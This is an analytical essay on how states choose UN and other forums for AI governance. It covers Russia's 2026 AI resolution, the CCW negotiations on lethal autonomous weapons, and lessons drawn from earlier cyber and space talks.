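In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives the vote as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions and dates it to 25 November. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the same votes for and against but only 42 abstentions. Sputnik published it at 04:49 GMT on 25 November, when it was still the 24th in New York, so the committee probably voted on the 24th. On either count, more states opposed the draft or abstained than supported it. The plenary is due to consider the draft in December.

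The Russian draft resolution on AI has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as its co-sponsors. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI and development, and much of it concerns support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, describes that support as the draft's subject. One provision requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle, in wording close to that of the American resolution of 2024.

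Because so much of the content was familiar, the argument was largely about procedure. Russia said that the draft created no duplicate processes. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had held substantive discussions there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom pointed out that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. The United States, however, objected to the content because it thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

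Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft was free of politics and that Western governments had used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and development aid. He said the countries that supported the draft wanted to build their digital future without taking orders from a few states and corporations. Cuba argued in the committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and setting the rules for it.

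Russia and the EU could both be right about the process. The draft creates no new body, unlike Russia's 2018 cyber resolution, but a majority can also influence a process by telling it what to do. Western governments made a similar complaint about the second OEWG in 2020. The EU's objection is strongest if the draft settles questions that the Dialogue or another UN process was supposed to discuss, and weaker where the draft only repeats what the Assembly has already decided, as the human rights provision does.

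The objection was not purely Western, as two developing countries also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Its concern is more practical than the dispute over duplication, because governments that cannot afford to attend a universal forum gain little from it.

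The 79 votes in favour match Russia's total for the cybercrime treaty in 2019, though the supporters may differ, and are well below its total for the 2018 cyber resolution. Many governments may have abstained partly because they had no competing draft to support. On cyber security, many had voted for both rival texts, but that option was not available to a government that wanted the UN to lead on AI and did not want Russia to define how.

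### Autonomous weapons: three decisions in three months

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Leaving the instrument's nature open let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same document as those that wanted voluntary guidelines. The Dutch chair presented a draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took that view.

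On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The countries agreed by consensus, so neither the United States nor Russia blocked the text. It was easier for both to accept because it left open whether any of its contents would become law. The space experts' 2024 reservation had served the same purpose.

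In New York on 29 October, the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Assembly had adopted the previous year's resolution by almost the same margin, 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). But that 2025 text had only asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", so the sponsors had made a stronger request without losing many votes.

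The 163 states that supported the resolution may not all support a treaty, because the resolution refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a figure from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up a large majority of its members, but a majority cannot decide anything there.

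The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, had suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Both plans would have led to a protocol, the form in which the CCW makes binding rules. The EU wanted an ambitious mandate but left the legal form open. The United States wanted to keep working by consensus towards a non-binding instrument, and Russia thought it was too early to discuss restrictions or bans.

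The conference began with a dispute over procedure. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) cites reports that Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society groups, and that this pushed the discussions into an informal format. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gives a similar account in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), saying that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia had held up the space group in much the same way in April 2025.

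When EconoTimes published its article on 20 November, the public draft report did not yet show whether negotiations would begin. After talking through the night, states asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it should be binding. According to Rauf, the drafters avoided the word "negotiate", and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The new mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, which asked the group to write only the elements of an instrument.

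Governments and campaigners judged the outcome very differently. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended it as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called it an achievement, but conceded in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that it might also be seen as falling short. The Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of the year. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

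The large vote in October did not overcome the veto in November. It may have made it harder for the United States and Russia to refuse completely, since they had to accept some further work on an instrument, but there is no direct evidence that it changed either country's position. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW's parties failed to agree on strong enough rules. Rauf thinks the governments most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to do the same for autonomous weapons if the next two years produce nothing. This would be competitive regime creation in the strict sense, because a new treaty conference would belong to neither the CCW nor the Assembly.

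### What Russia and the United States look for in a forum

In 2018 Russia and the United States each defended their choice of cyber group on principle, with Russia citing openness. On AI, they sometimes oppose each other and sometimes vote together.

| Subject | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security, 2018 | Open group of all UN members | Expert group of 25 states |
| Civilian AI, 2026 | Assembly resolution, passed by majority | Opposed the resolution |
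| LAWS, 2026 | CCW, by consensus; no early restrictions | CCW, by consensus; non-binding instrument |
| Military AI, 2025–26 | Voted no in 2025; attended in June 2026, but opposed binding measures | Voted no in 2025; did not attend in June 2026 |

A state's stated principle and the result it expects often favour the same forum, so its choice is most informative when they favour different ones. Russia faced such a choice on autonomous weapons. If it valued openness above all, it should have welcomed observers and preferred the General Assembly, since at least 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW. Instead it relied on the CCW, where it has a veto, and objected to the observers. In the Second Committee, where no state has a veto, it passed a text over 57 objections.

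Russia could argue more narrowly that a majority may start a discussion or express an opinion, but that no state should have to follow a new rule without agreeing to it. This principle fits more of the record, including the 2026 votes and the cyber OEWG, which a majority created but which then worked by consensus. It does not explain why Russia wants binding rules for cyber security and space but considers them premature for autonomous weapons. Military interest is a simpler explanation. The Associated Press counts Russia and the United States among the leading developers of AI weapons, and says that both want more freedom to build them.

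American policy has been more consistent on the form of the rules than on the choice of forum. The United States preferred voluntary norms on cyber security and space, and it prefers a non-binding instrument on LAWS. But its attitude to the Assembly has changed quickly. In 2024 it led the first AI resolution and voted for the Dutch-Korean text on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar version. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

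The United States' fear of centralised control is also a matter of principle, and it helps explain why the country skipped the exchanges of June 2026, even though they were informal and could not bind anyone. But the Assembly had the same members and powers in 2024, when American diplomats were willing to use it. Between the two votes, the United States had a new president who spoke of global dominance in AI, so the change in American policy explains the shift better than any change in the forum. The fear of centralised control also did not stop the United States from accepting two more years of talks in the CCW, where it can block the outcome.

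The outcomes Russia and the United States expected therefore explain their choices better than their stated principles do. This evidence is limited, because a government that votes against a resolution may object to its wording rather than to the forum. These two motives are especially hard to separate in the votes on lethal autonomous weapons. The General Assembly did not propose taking the talks away from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so Russia and the United States were voting against a request to negotiate, not against a change of forum.

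Another vote makes it less likely that the pattern depends on the rivalry between those two. In 2025 the Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which calls for humans to keep control of them, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain and France had supported many of the UN's efforts on responsible technology, but they voted against it, as did the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. Six of the nine opponents had nuclear weapons. Britain had won support for its open group on space in the same forum.

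## Does the comparison with AI hold?

Governments chose cyber and space forums based on the results they expected, and they are doing the same with AI. This makes the older cases relevant but does not settle whether AI needs one international forum or several. Researchers have debated that question since before most of today's AI tracks existed, drawing more on trade, climate and nuclear energy than on the UN cyber groups.

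### One forum or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. They see two clear advantages. The first is power. Once the World Trade Organization existed, negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. No comparable body oversees environmental treaties, so they can conflict with each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged substitute chemicals that created a problem for the climate treaties because they are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. The second advantage is cost, since a single body spares governments and civil society from paying several times over for travel, reporting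 and specialist staff.

But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and his co-authors expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. A central body can also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, its failure affects every issue it handles, and if it survives without working it can block better efforts. The states designing it must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A badly designed central body could therefore be worse than fragmentation.

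*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that the UN should be at the core of AI governance and objects to "small cliques" writing exclusive rules. The objection is fair, given how many countries have no part in the main initiatives outside the UN. But the proposed remedy is milder than a single forum, since the Scientific Panel would guide and coordinate existing bodies.

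Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) want something similar in *Global AI governance*, although they start from the opposite side. They describe the present arrangement as a weak regime complex, because its institutions mostly work in isolation, and they would strengthen it by aligning goals, sharing information and creating ways to resolve conflicts. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the few scarce materials that nuclear inspectors can watch, and because an agency would need unprecedented access to private companies. They prefer climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed, governments relied less on one central bargain and more on action by states, cities and companies, informed by a shared scientific panel. They concede that AI involves sharper disputes over values and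 more competition between states than climate policy does.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons for preferring several institutions: they can divide the work, each can have the members its subject requires, and they can make progress without a treaty. The paper also acknowledges two drawbacks, incoherence and forum shopping, and calls cyberspace a "cautionary tale" in which discord among great powers produced extreme fragmentation. That judgement covered far more than the UN groups, but it fits them less well now, because states agreed on a single permanent cyber forum sixteen months after the paper was published.

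Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, doubts that the design of institutions is the main problem. Reviewing a later book by Maas, he objects that the "we" who should govern AI hides large differences in power and incentive, and argues that major changes to global institutions have usually needed a crisis. The cyber record supports him on power, since no arrangement of groups has produced agreement on self-defence. It supports him less on crisis, because states created the Global Mechanism under a deadline and the threat of rival forums, though it is modest compared with the institutions he has in mind, such as the UN.

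### Cyber policy or the World Summit?

The fullest case for learning from cyber policy is *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), from the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and civil society. It argues that cyber security is closer to AI than aviation, chemicals or nuclear energy are, because it shares AI's rapid innovation and much of its infrastructure. The paper credits cyber diplomacy with building trust, establishing that international law applies to cyberspace, giving outside organisations a growing role and getting incident responders and police to cooperate. It also lists failings, including slow talks, difficulty ranking threats, overlapping rules and weak enforcement. Its most useful observation for AI is that governments find it somewhat easier to discuss how a technology is used than how to control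 innovation on ethical grounds.

However, the blueprint covers only a small part of AI governance. Rice and Lindsey Curtet concentrate on hostile uses of AI, above all in cyberattacks, where the existing cyber rules apply almost by definition. They expected AI to change the speed and number of attacks more than their nature, at least in the short term. Microsoft and two cyber security companies helped fund the work, and most of the 50 people who answered its survey came from Europe and North America. These limits don't make the argument wrong, but it offers little evidence that cyber diplomacy can guide talks on, say, an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

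Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, look instead to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital policy that is more than two decades old. They praise it for including companies, technologists and civil society, for tying digital policy to development, and for avoiding a global treaty and UN control of technical standards. The summit created the Internet Governance Forum, which states made permanent in 2025. Its weakness was that discussion led to few tangible results, and there was little means of holding anyone to account.

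The World Summit is the better precedent for the Global Dialogue, which is also for discussion rather than negotiation and shared a venue with the Summit's annual forum in July 2026. But the Summit is a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because governments have less reason to exclude critics from a forum that cannot bind them. It might have been less open if it had negotiated over military conduct. The cyber and space groups did have to do so, and their experience is more relevant wherever one state can block a text.

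### What the cases have in common

Cyber tools, satellites and AI all have civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to define what a rule should cover, as states found in the space talks. The expert group on autonomous weapons has a similar problem. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing both could narrow the group's work too far. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) trace such arguments to states' interest in keeping certain weapons outside any future instrument.

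Great-power rivalry also affects all three fields, although the main rivals differ somewhat. Russia led the challenge on cyber security, usually with Chinese support. On AI, China is the main competitor of the United States, and their competition extends well beyond negotiations. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls on computer chips undermined prospects for cooperation.

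Like the 11 cyber norms, most AI commitments are voluntary, so governments are free to neglect them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency to put it into practice.

The closest likeness is the demand for a seat. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared China's proposed organisation with 14 other AI instruments and bodies. They scored how strongly each one emphasised five themes and combined the scores:

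orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

China's proposal scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. Only the proposal and an earlier Chinese initiative were both open to every state and clearly leaned towards sovereignty and development. Guey and his co-authors, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, call this competitive regime creation. They scored the proposal from its founding statement, which is likely to be broader than a negotiated text, and gave it one point out of five for institutional machinery. Still, its appeal resembles that of Russia's 2018 proposal, whose openness attracted governments that the expert groups had left out. Many of those governments also voted for the American text, so countries that join a Chinese-led body to get a seat may not share all of China's aims.

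### Where the comparison breaks down

| How AI differs | Lesson from cyber that becomes stronger | Lesson from cyber that becomes weaker or void |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hold the leading capability | Keeping outside organisations out is costly | Weaker: wide agreement among states gives rules political force |
| The technology can outrun a two-year mandate | Relying on one forum is risky | Weaker: states can afford to settle principles first and details later |
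| Civilian and military AI have separate mandates | – | Weaker: a second track can rewrite the first track's rules |
| There are about a dozen tracks | Small delegations cannot follow everything | Void outside the UN: the General Assembly can merge rivals |
| No agreed list of norms covers AI as a whole | A shared text steadies later talks | Void for most AI topics: newcomers will defend what exists |

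**Companies.** Private firms also own much of the infrastructure in cyberspace, but the cyber norms cover what states do, and states can keep them by restraining their own agencies. With the most advanced AI, as Chesterman points out, a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments have power over those companies, but an international norm changes nothing until they use it. Companies can also choose among commitments. By January 2026 most major developers had signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had signed. The records of the GGE and OEWG contain no evidence on forum shopping by companies, because companies had no commitments to choose between there. The comparison works better for weapons, which states buy and use themselves.

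**Speed.** The cyber norms of 2015 remain useful because they describe conduct, such as damaging a power grid, rather than particular software. States could rely on them during the almost five years they took to design a permanent forum. AI negotiators have less agreed text to rely on, and even the subject of their talks changes quickly. The summit series began with AI safety in 2023. By 2025 it had turned to "AI Action", and Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes. Supporters of having several forums can fairly argue that one may advance while another is stuck, but a slow forum can also delay the others. Bruun and colleagues found that states were cautious about acting on autonomous weapons elsewhere while they waited for the expert group in Geneva to finish.

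**Separate mandates.** In 2018 the General Assembly could produce a rival list of cyber norms because both groups had the same five topics. The Global Dialogue has no mandate to write a rival text on weapons, so this route to norm dilution is mostly closed. But separating civilian from military AI leaves a gap, because a civilian system might help someone design a biological weapon and the talks on military AI are not set up to deal with that. The two cyber groups covered the same topics, so they offer little guidance on gaps between forums. The separation is also less firm outside the UN, since the EU's 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI includes defence among its 11 flagship sectors.

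**The number of tracks.** An earlier study cited by Guey and his co-authors found more than a hundred institutions of all kinds that deal with AI governance. The burden on governments already shows in their submissions. In 2024, 73 states sent the UN Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons, but a year later only 31 sent views on military AI more broadly. Bruun and her co-authors think states have less capacity to address the wider subject, or less developed positions on it. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competing models led by the United States, China and the UN narrow the choices of countries with limited capacity.

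The Assembly could merge its two space groups, but China's proposed organisation and the Council of Europe's treaty have no common parent body that could merge them. A merger remains possible inside the UN. Just Security, an American law and policy publication, suggests that the June 2026 exchanges on military AI could lead to a single process. In 2021 each sponsor of a cyber group could block the other's report, and that pressure may have helped the groups. The pressure is weaker now because the Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs, not a consensus text. A government that dislikes the Dialogue can stay away, as the United States did from its launch, but it has no text to block.

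**The missing norms.** AI's lack of agreed norms is the most important difference, because the strongest evidence against norm dilution is that newcomers to the OEWG defended wording the experts had already agreed. Rice and Lindsey Curtet describe AI governance as a set of mostly non-binding principles and codes "without a common foundation". If two forums write first drafts at the same time, neither can appeal to an older text, and a consensus rule lets any state block new rules but has no existing ones to protect. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception. The expert group has long agreed that humanitarian law applies and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, so later texts can be checked for backsliding.

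Some researchers think a foundation is forming anyway. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and finds that these bodies have converged on priorities such as accountability and data protection. Their methods still differ. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials to authorise AI-assisted decisions, while the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects them. Turobov argues that different rules like these can give equivalent protection.

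That is plausible for transparency, but governments that agree on a priority can still follow opposite practices. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet Roberts and his co-authors report that the EU's approach to facial recognition involved banning it, while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. The cyber norms are more specific than a shared commitment to fairness, and governments still disagree about what they require. Shared priorities may make it easier to agree on AI norms, but they cannot yet serve as a starting point for negotiations, as the 2015 text did for the OEWG.

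### How much two cases can prove

Even where the analogy holds, there is little evidence. Three of the five cyber groups before the split produced a substantive report, as did all three after it. If the chance of success had stayed at three in five and the groups were independent, three successes in a row would happen about 22% of the time (0.6³). But the groups were not independent, because many of the same governments took part in all of them and later groups built on earlier texts.

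There is no control group for the 2018 decision to create two cyber forums, because the single expert groups that failed in 2017 and 2019 faced different disputes. Rivalry also leads states to create competing forums and makes agreement harder in any forum, so a simple comparison would attribute to the second forum damage that the rivalry had caused. Cihon and colleagues similarly warn that the problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical". States with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a cyberwar treaty, and rearranging the forums would not remove their interest in doing so.

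The cyber and space cases are only partly independent tests. In both, the United States, Russia and China were the leading powers, their governments met in the same First Committee, and most of the groups worked by consensus. The camps swapped formats between the two cases, which helps separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of its sponsor. But neither case shows how parallel tracks work when the main rivals are different, or when one of them declines to attend.

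Two cases can still disprove a general claim. The GGE's guidance of May 2021 shows that a rival forum does not always weaken the rules, and the space group's lost weeks in 2025 show that a merger does not always end a dispute. But two cases are not enough to predict how often either will happen with AI.

Talks on AI itself are starting to provide better evidence. When the General Assembly held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, 96 states took part. Most said the talks should complement the Geneva group, not replace it, which counts against the idea that a second forum automatically draws governments away from the first. But the Geneva group was then due to finish in 2026, so its supporters had little to lose by waiting. Its new mandate runs to 2028 and still leaves open whether the result should be binding, so waiting will be harder for them.

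## Design choices for overlapping AI tracks

When governments set up an AI track, they choose what it covers, which earlier texts it starts from, when it reports, when it ends, who pays for small delegations and how it makes decisions. They made the same six choices for the cyber and space groups, with mixed results. The new "structured dialogue" on military AI is a useful case for examining these choices because it will run beside two older tracks that cover some of the same topics.

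| | Structured dialogue | REAIM summits | LAWS group in the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military AI in general | Military AI in general | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Main powers | China supports a UN process, Russia sets conditions, the United States skipped the June exchanges | Russia not invited, the United States cooler than before | All three take part |
| What states do there | Discuss | Sign voluntary texts | Draft an instrument by consensus |

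Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. The LAWS group met for ten days in 2025, and the cyber and space forums each normally meet for about ten days a year. With the three days of exchanges on military AI in June 2026, a diplomat covering all four subjects would spend about 33 days a year in meetings, in two cities.

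Few governments have said how they would respond to each of the measures below, so most of the predicted resistance is inferred from their past votes and objections.

### Divide the work by subject, not by sponsor

The two cyber groups had the same five topics, so the UN ended up with two lists of norms. At the June exchanges, most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many suggested an open-ended working group. Just Security reports that several wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building or the design of responsible systems, because they thought a narrower group would be more effective.

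Applied to military AI, this would leave autonomous weapons with the CCW and assign decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a commander, to the dialogue. The REAIM summits would concentrate on bringing in companies. The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support would still cause trouble. According to Klare, participants in June discussed the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran. If an officer approves such a system's suggestions in a few seconds, a human has formally made the decision, so the weapon falls outside the usual description of LAWS. But whether the officer exercised real judgment is a question the LAWS group has been debating for years, and the two forums could answer it differently.

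A strict division would also leave gaps. The CCW talks focus on humanitarian law, and Bruun and colleagues report that many states therefore welcomed the chance to discuss other matters at the 2025 New York consultations, including police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. The dialogue's mandate would have to include both subjects explicitly.

The space talks are the best argument against relying on a division by subject. The rival space groups had different subjects, but each camp sponsored the subject it preferred, so Russia lost little by rejecting the report of the group Britain had proposed. Dividing the work this way helps only if each camp wants something from both groups. Austria, which sponsors the Assembly's resolution on LAWS, would probably oppose reserving autonomous weapons for the CCW, since it may later want to move them to the Assembly.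 Russia has called REAIM "destructive" and would probably not accept a mandate that gave the summits a recognised share of the work.

### Start from agreed text

Newcomers to the first cyber OEWG defended the 2015 norms even though the group's mandate contained an edited version of them, so an agreed text can survive a change of forum. The UN General Assembly has already built on existing texts to some extent in its work on military AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a draft resolution that the United States sponsored with 21 other countries, opens by affirming international law, including the UN Charter. In the final resolution, the Assembly also acknowledged principles and norms that governments had developed elsewhere. "Acknowledging" is a weak word, which the cyber OEWG used to mention the Russian list without endorsing it.

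Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose a related rule for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Before writing anything new, governments would take five steps to determine whether they could adapt an existing cyber framework.

For the military AI dialogue, the safest texts to affirm are the LAWS group's agreed principles that humanitarian law applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The REAIM documents are a poor choice because only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Russia had not been invited. If a majority in the Assembly affirmed them, it would present a contested list as a UN standard, much as critics accused Russia of doing in 2018.

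Affirming a text also makes it harder to correct. In the LAWS talks, most states wanted to delete the word "lethal", because a weapon that only injures people or destroys property might escape the rules. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it and, as Bruun and colleagues note, cited the group's own title and mandate. Diplomats had chosen the word years earlier to name a group, and these states used it to argue about what the rules should cover. This is a reason to affirm a few general principles but not definitions.

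Even general principles would meet resistance. The United States accepts human judgment and control as useful guidance for obeying the law but denies that the law already requires them, while Austria and Pakistan say that it does. The United States would therefore oppose a mandate that affirmed human control as a legal duty, and Austria and Pakistan would oppose one that treated it only as guidance.

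### Put the reports in a useful order

In March 2021 the open cyber group agreed a general text, and in May the experts added detail to it. UN members have used a similar sequence within the military AI track. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarised governments' submissions, and states discussed that report at the June 2026 exchanges. According to UNODA, the Assembly had also asked for a factual summary of the exchanges in time for the First Committee's autumn session. At every stage, delegates could work from the previous stage's results without having to negotiate them, but a factual summary does not commit states to anything.

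Separate tracks are harder to sequence because the First Committee votes in October and the CCW's parties usually meet in November. As Just Security explained in July 2026, the dialogue's sponsors could act in October without knowing whether the LAWS group would continue, or wait and lose time. They chose to act in October.

The same problem will return in 2028, when the LAWS mandate ends. If the calendar stays the same, the First Committee may see the experts' text that autumn, but it will vote before the CCW's parties decide what to do with it. The Assembly could not respond to their decision until late 2029. The cyber sequence suggests that the dialogue should publish its general findings by early 2028, so that the LAWS experts can use them in their last sessions.

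A fixed order would let a government delay both reports by stalling the first, which is a serious drawback. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would refuse to make the LAWS group wait for the dialogue, with good reason, since states have already put off other steps while waiting for the LAWS group. Russia and the United States would probably object to any formal link that brought a text backed by a majority into talks where they have a veto.

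Annual briefings are a lighter option. *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025) reports on a workshop where officials and experts from 18 countries suggested that the chair of the space group brief the First Committee every year instead of waiting until the end of a four-year mandate. They also suggested that the UN's committee on peaceful uses of space, in Vienna, could write some technical rules that the security group in Geneva would then affirm. For military AI, annual briefings by the chairs of the dialogue and the LAWS group would let each use the other's work without having to wait for it.

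### Set an end date and agree on what follows

A deadline helped the second cyber OEWG reach its bargain, but the 2016–17 expert group missed its deadline and left no successor. Any track with a deadline therefore needs a plan for what happens if the group misses it.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet recommend sunset clauses and mandatory reviews so that AI rules can change with the technology. Their recommendation is about regulation, and the case for applying it to diplomatic groups rests on the cyber record. Two other tracks on military AI show what can happen without such a plan. The United States led a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but has suspended its efforts despite considerable support from like-minded states. Some observers expected the A Coruña summit to be the last in the REAIM series, until Kenya announced in June that it would host another in Nairobi in April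 2027. An article in Just Security recommends that the organisers work out what the summits can still add, and suggests giving countries in the Global South more access to the companies that develop AI.

For the LAWS group, a succession rule might send the draft to the General Assembly if the CCW's parties have not agreed on an instrument by the end of 2028. The parties would have to adopt this rule by consensus, and Russia and the United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would make their veto much less valuable. However, a majority in the Assembly could announce in advance that it will take up the subject if the CCW fails.

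Such an announcement could backfire, because if supporters of a treaty expect a friendlier forum in 2029, they have less reason to accept a modest agreement in 2028. A deadline puts pressure only on governments that expect to lose something when it passes, as both camps did in the cyber talks of 2025. The dialogue could avoid repeated arguments about its successor by copying the cyber mechanism, which is permanent but subject to regular review.

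### Pay for small states to attend

The fellowship for women diplomats in the cyber talks suggests that modest sums can change who speaks. Reitmann found a similar need in the space talks, where officials and experts based in the capitals of many Global South countries cannot afford to travel to Geneva or New York. Participants said their absence noticeably affected the substance of the discussions. The workshop proposed regional meetings before and after the main session, like those Australia and Singapore have convened in Oceania. One participant said that training officials at home had led a government to support a wider variety of proposals.

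On civilian AI, Pielemeier and colleagues report that a project called MAP-AI and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, helped civil society experts travel to the first Global Dialogue. This support did not cover government delegates, whose travel costs were Zambia's reason for abstaining in November.

A fund for the military AI dialogue need not be large. At a hypothetical $5,000 per trip, bringing one official from each of 60 countries to two sessions a year would cost $600,000. That is less than half the $1.3 million the UN expected to spend on the cyber expert group of 2018.

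Meeting in New York would also save money, because every UN member has a mission there and some have none in Geneva. But it would make coordination harder, because the LAWS experts and much of the disarmament community meet in Geneva.

The United States would probably resist paying through the UN's regular budget, since it regards a UN role in determining the future of AI as a violation of national sovereignty. It may be less opposed to a voluntary fund at UNIDIR, whose new centre on AI, peace and security has received money from all five major nuclear powers (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). But a voluntary fund would depend on its donors, as the cyber fellowship does. Paying for delegates' travel also wouldn't guarantee them time to speak. The CCW's parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one and used it for administrative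 decisions (Varella, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2025).

### Consensus or a vote

The 2021 cyber reports were adopted by consensus, so they had the support of the United States, Russia and China, but the consensus rule also let Russia hold up the space group for most of its first year. Governments are now arguing about consensus in talks on military AI. In June Russia submitted a working paper and said it did not object to a multilateral dialogue, provided the dialogue worked by consensus, was inclusive and involved all the major powers.

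Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make both Russia and the United States more willing to take part. This looks doubtful for the United States, because the present administration would almost certainly stay out of any UN process on military AI, according to the same article. The dialogue's sponsors might therefore give Russia a veto in return for its participation and still not get the United States to join.

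Voting would not bring unwilling states into the talks either. The United Nations reports that the General Assembly approved the 2025 resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, but the United States stayed away from the talks the resolution created. A majority can adopt a strong text, but some of the armed forces it is meant to restrain will belong to governments that voted against it.

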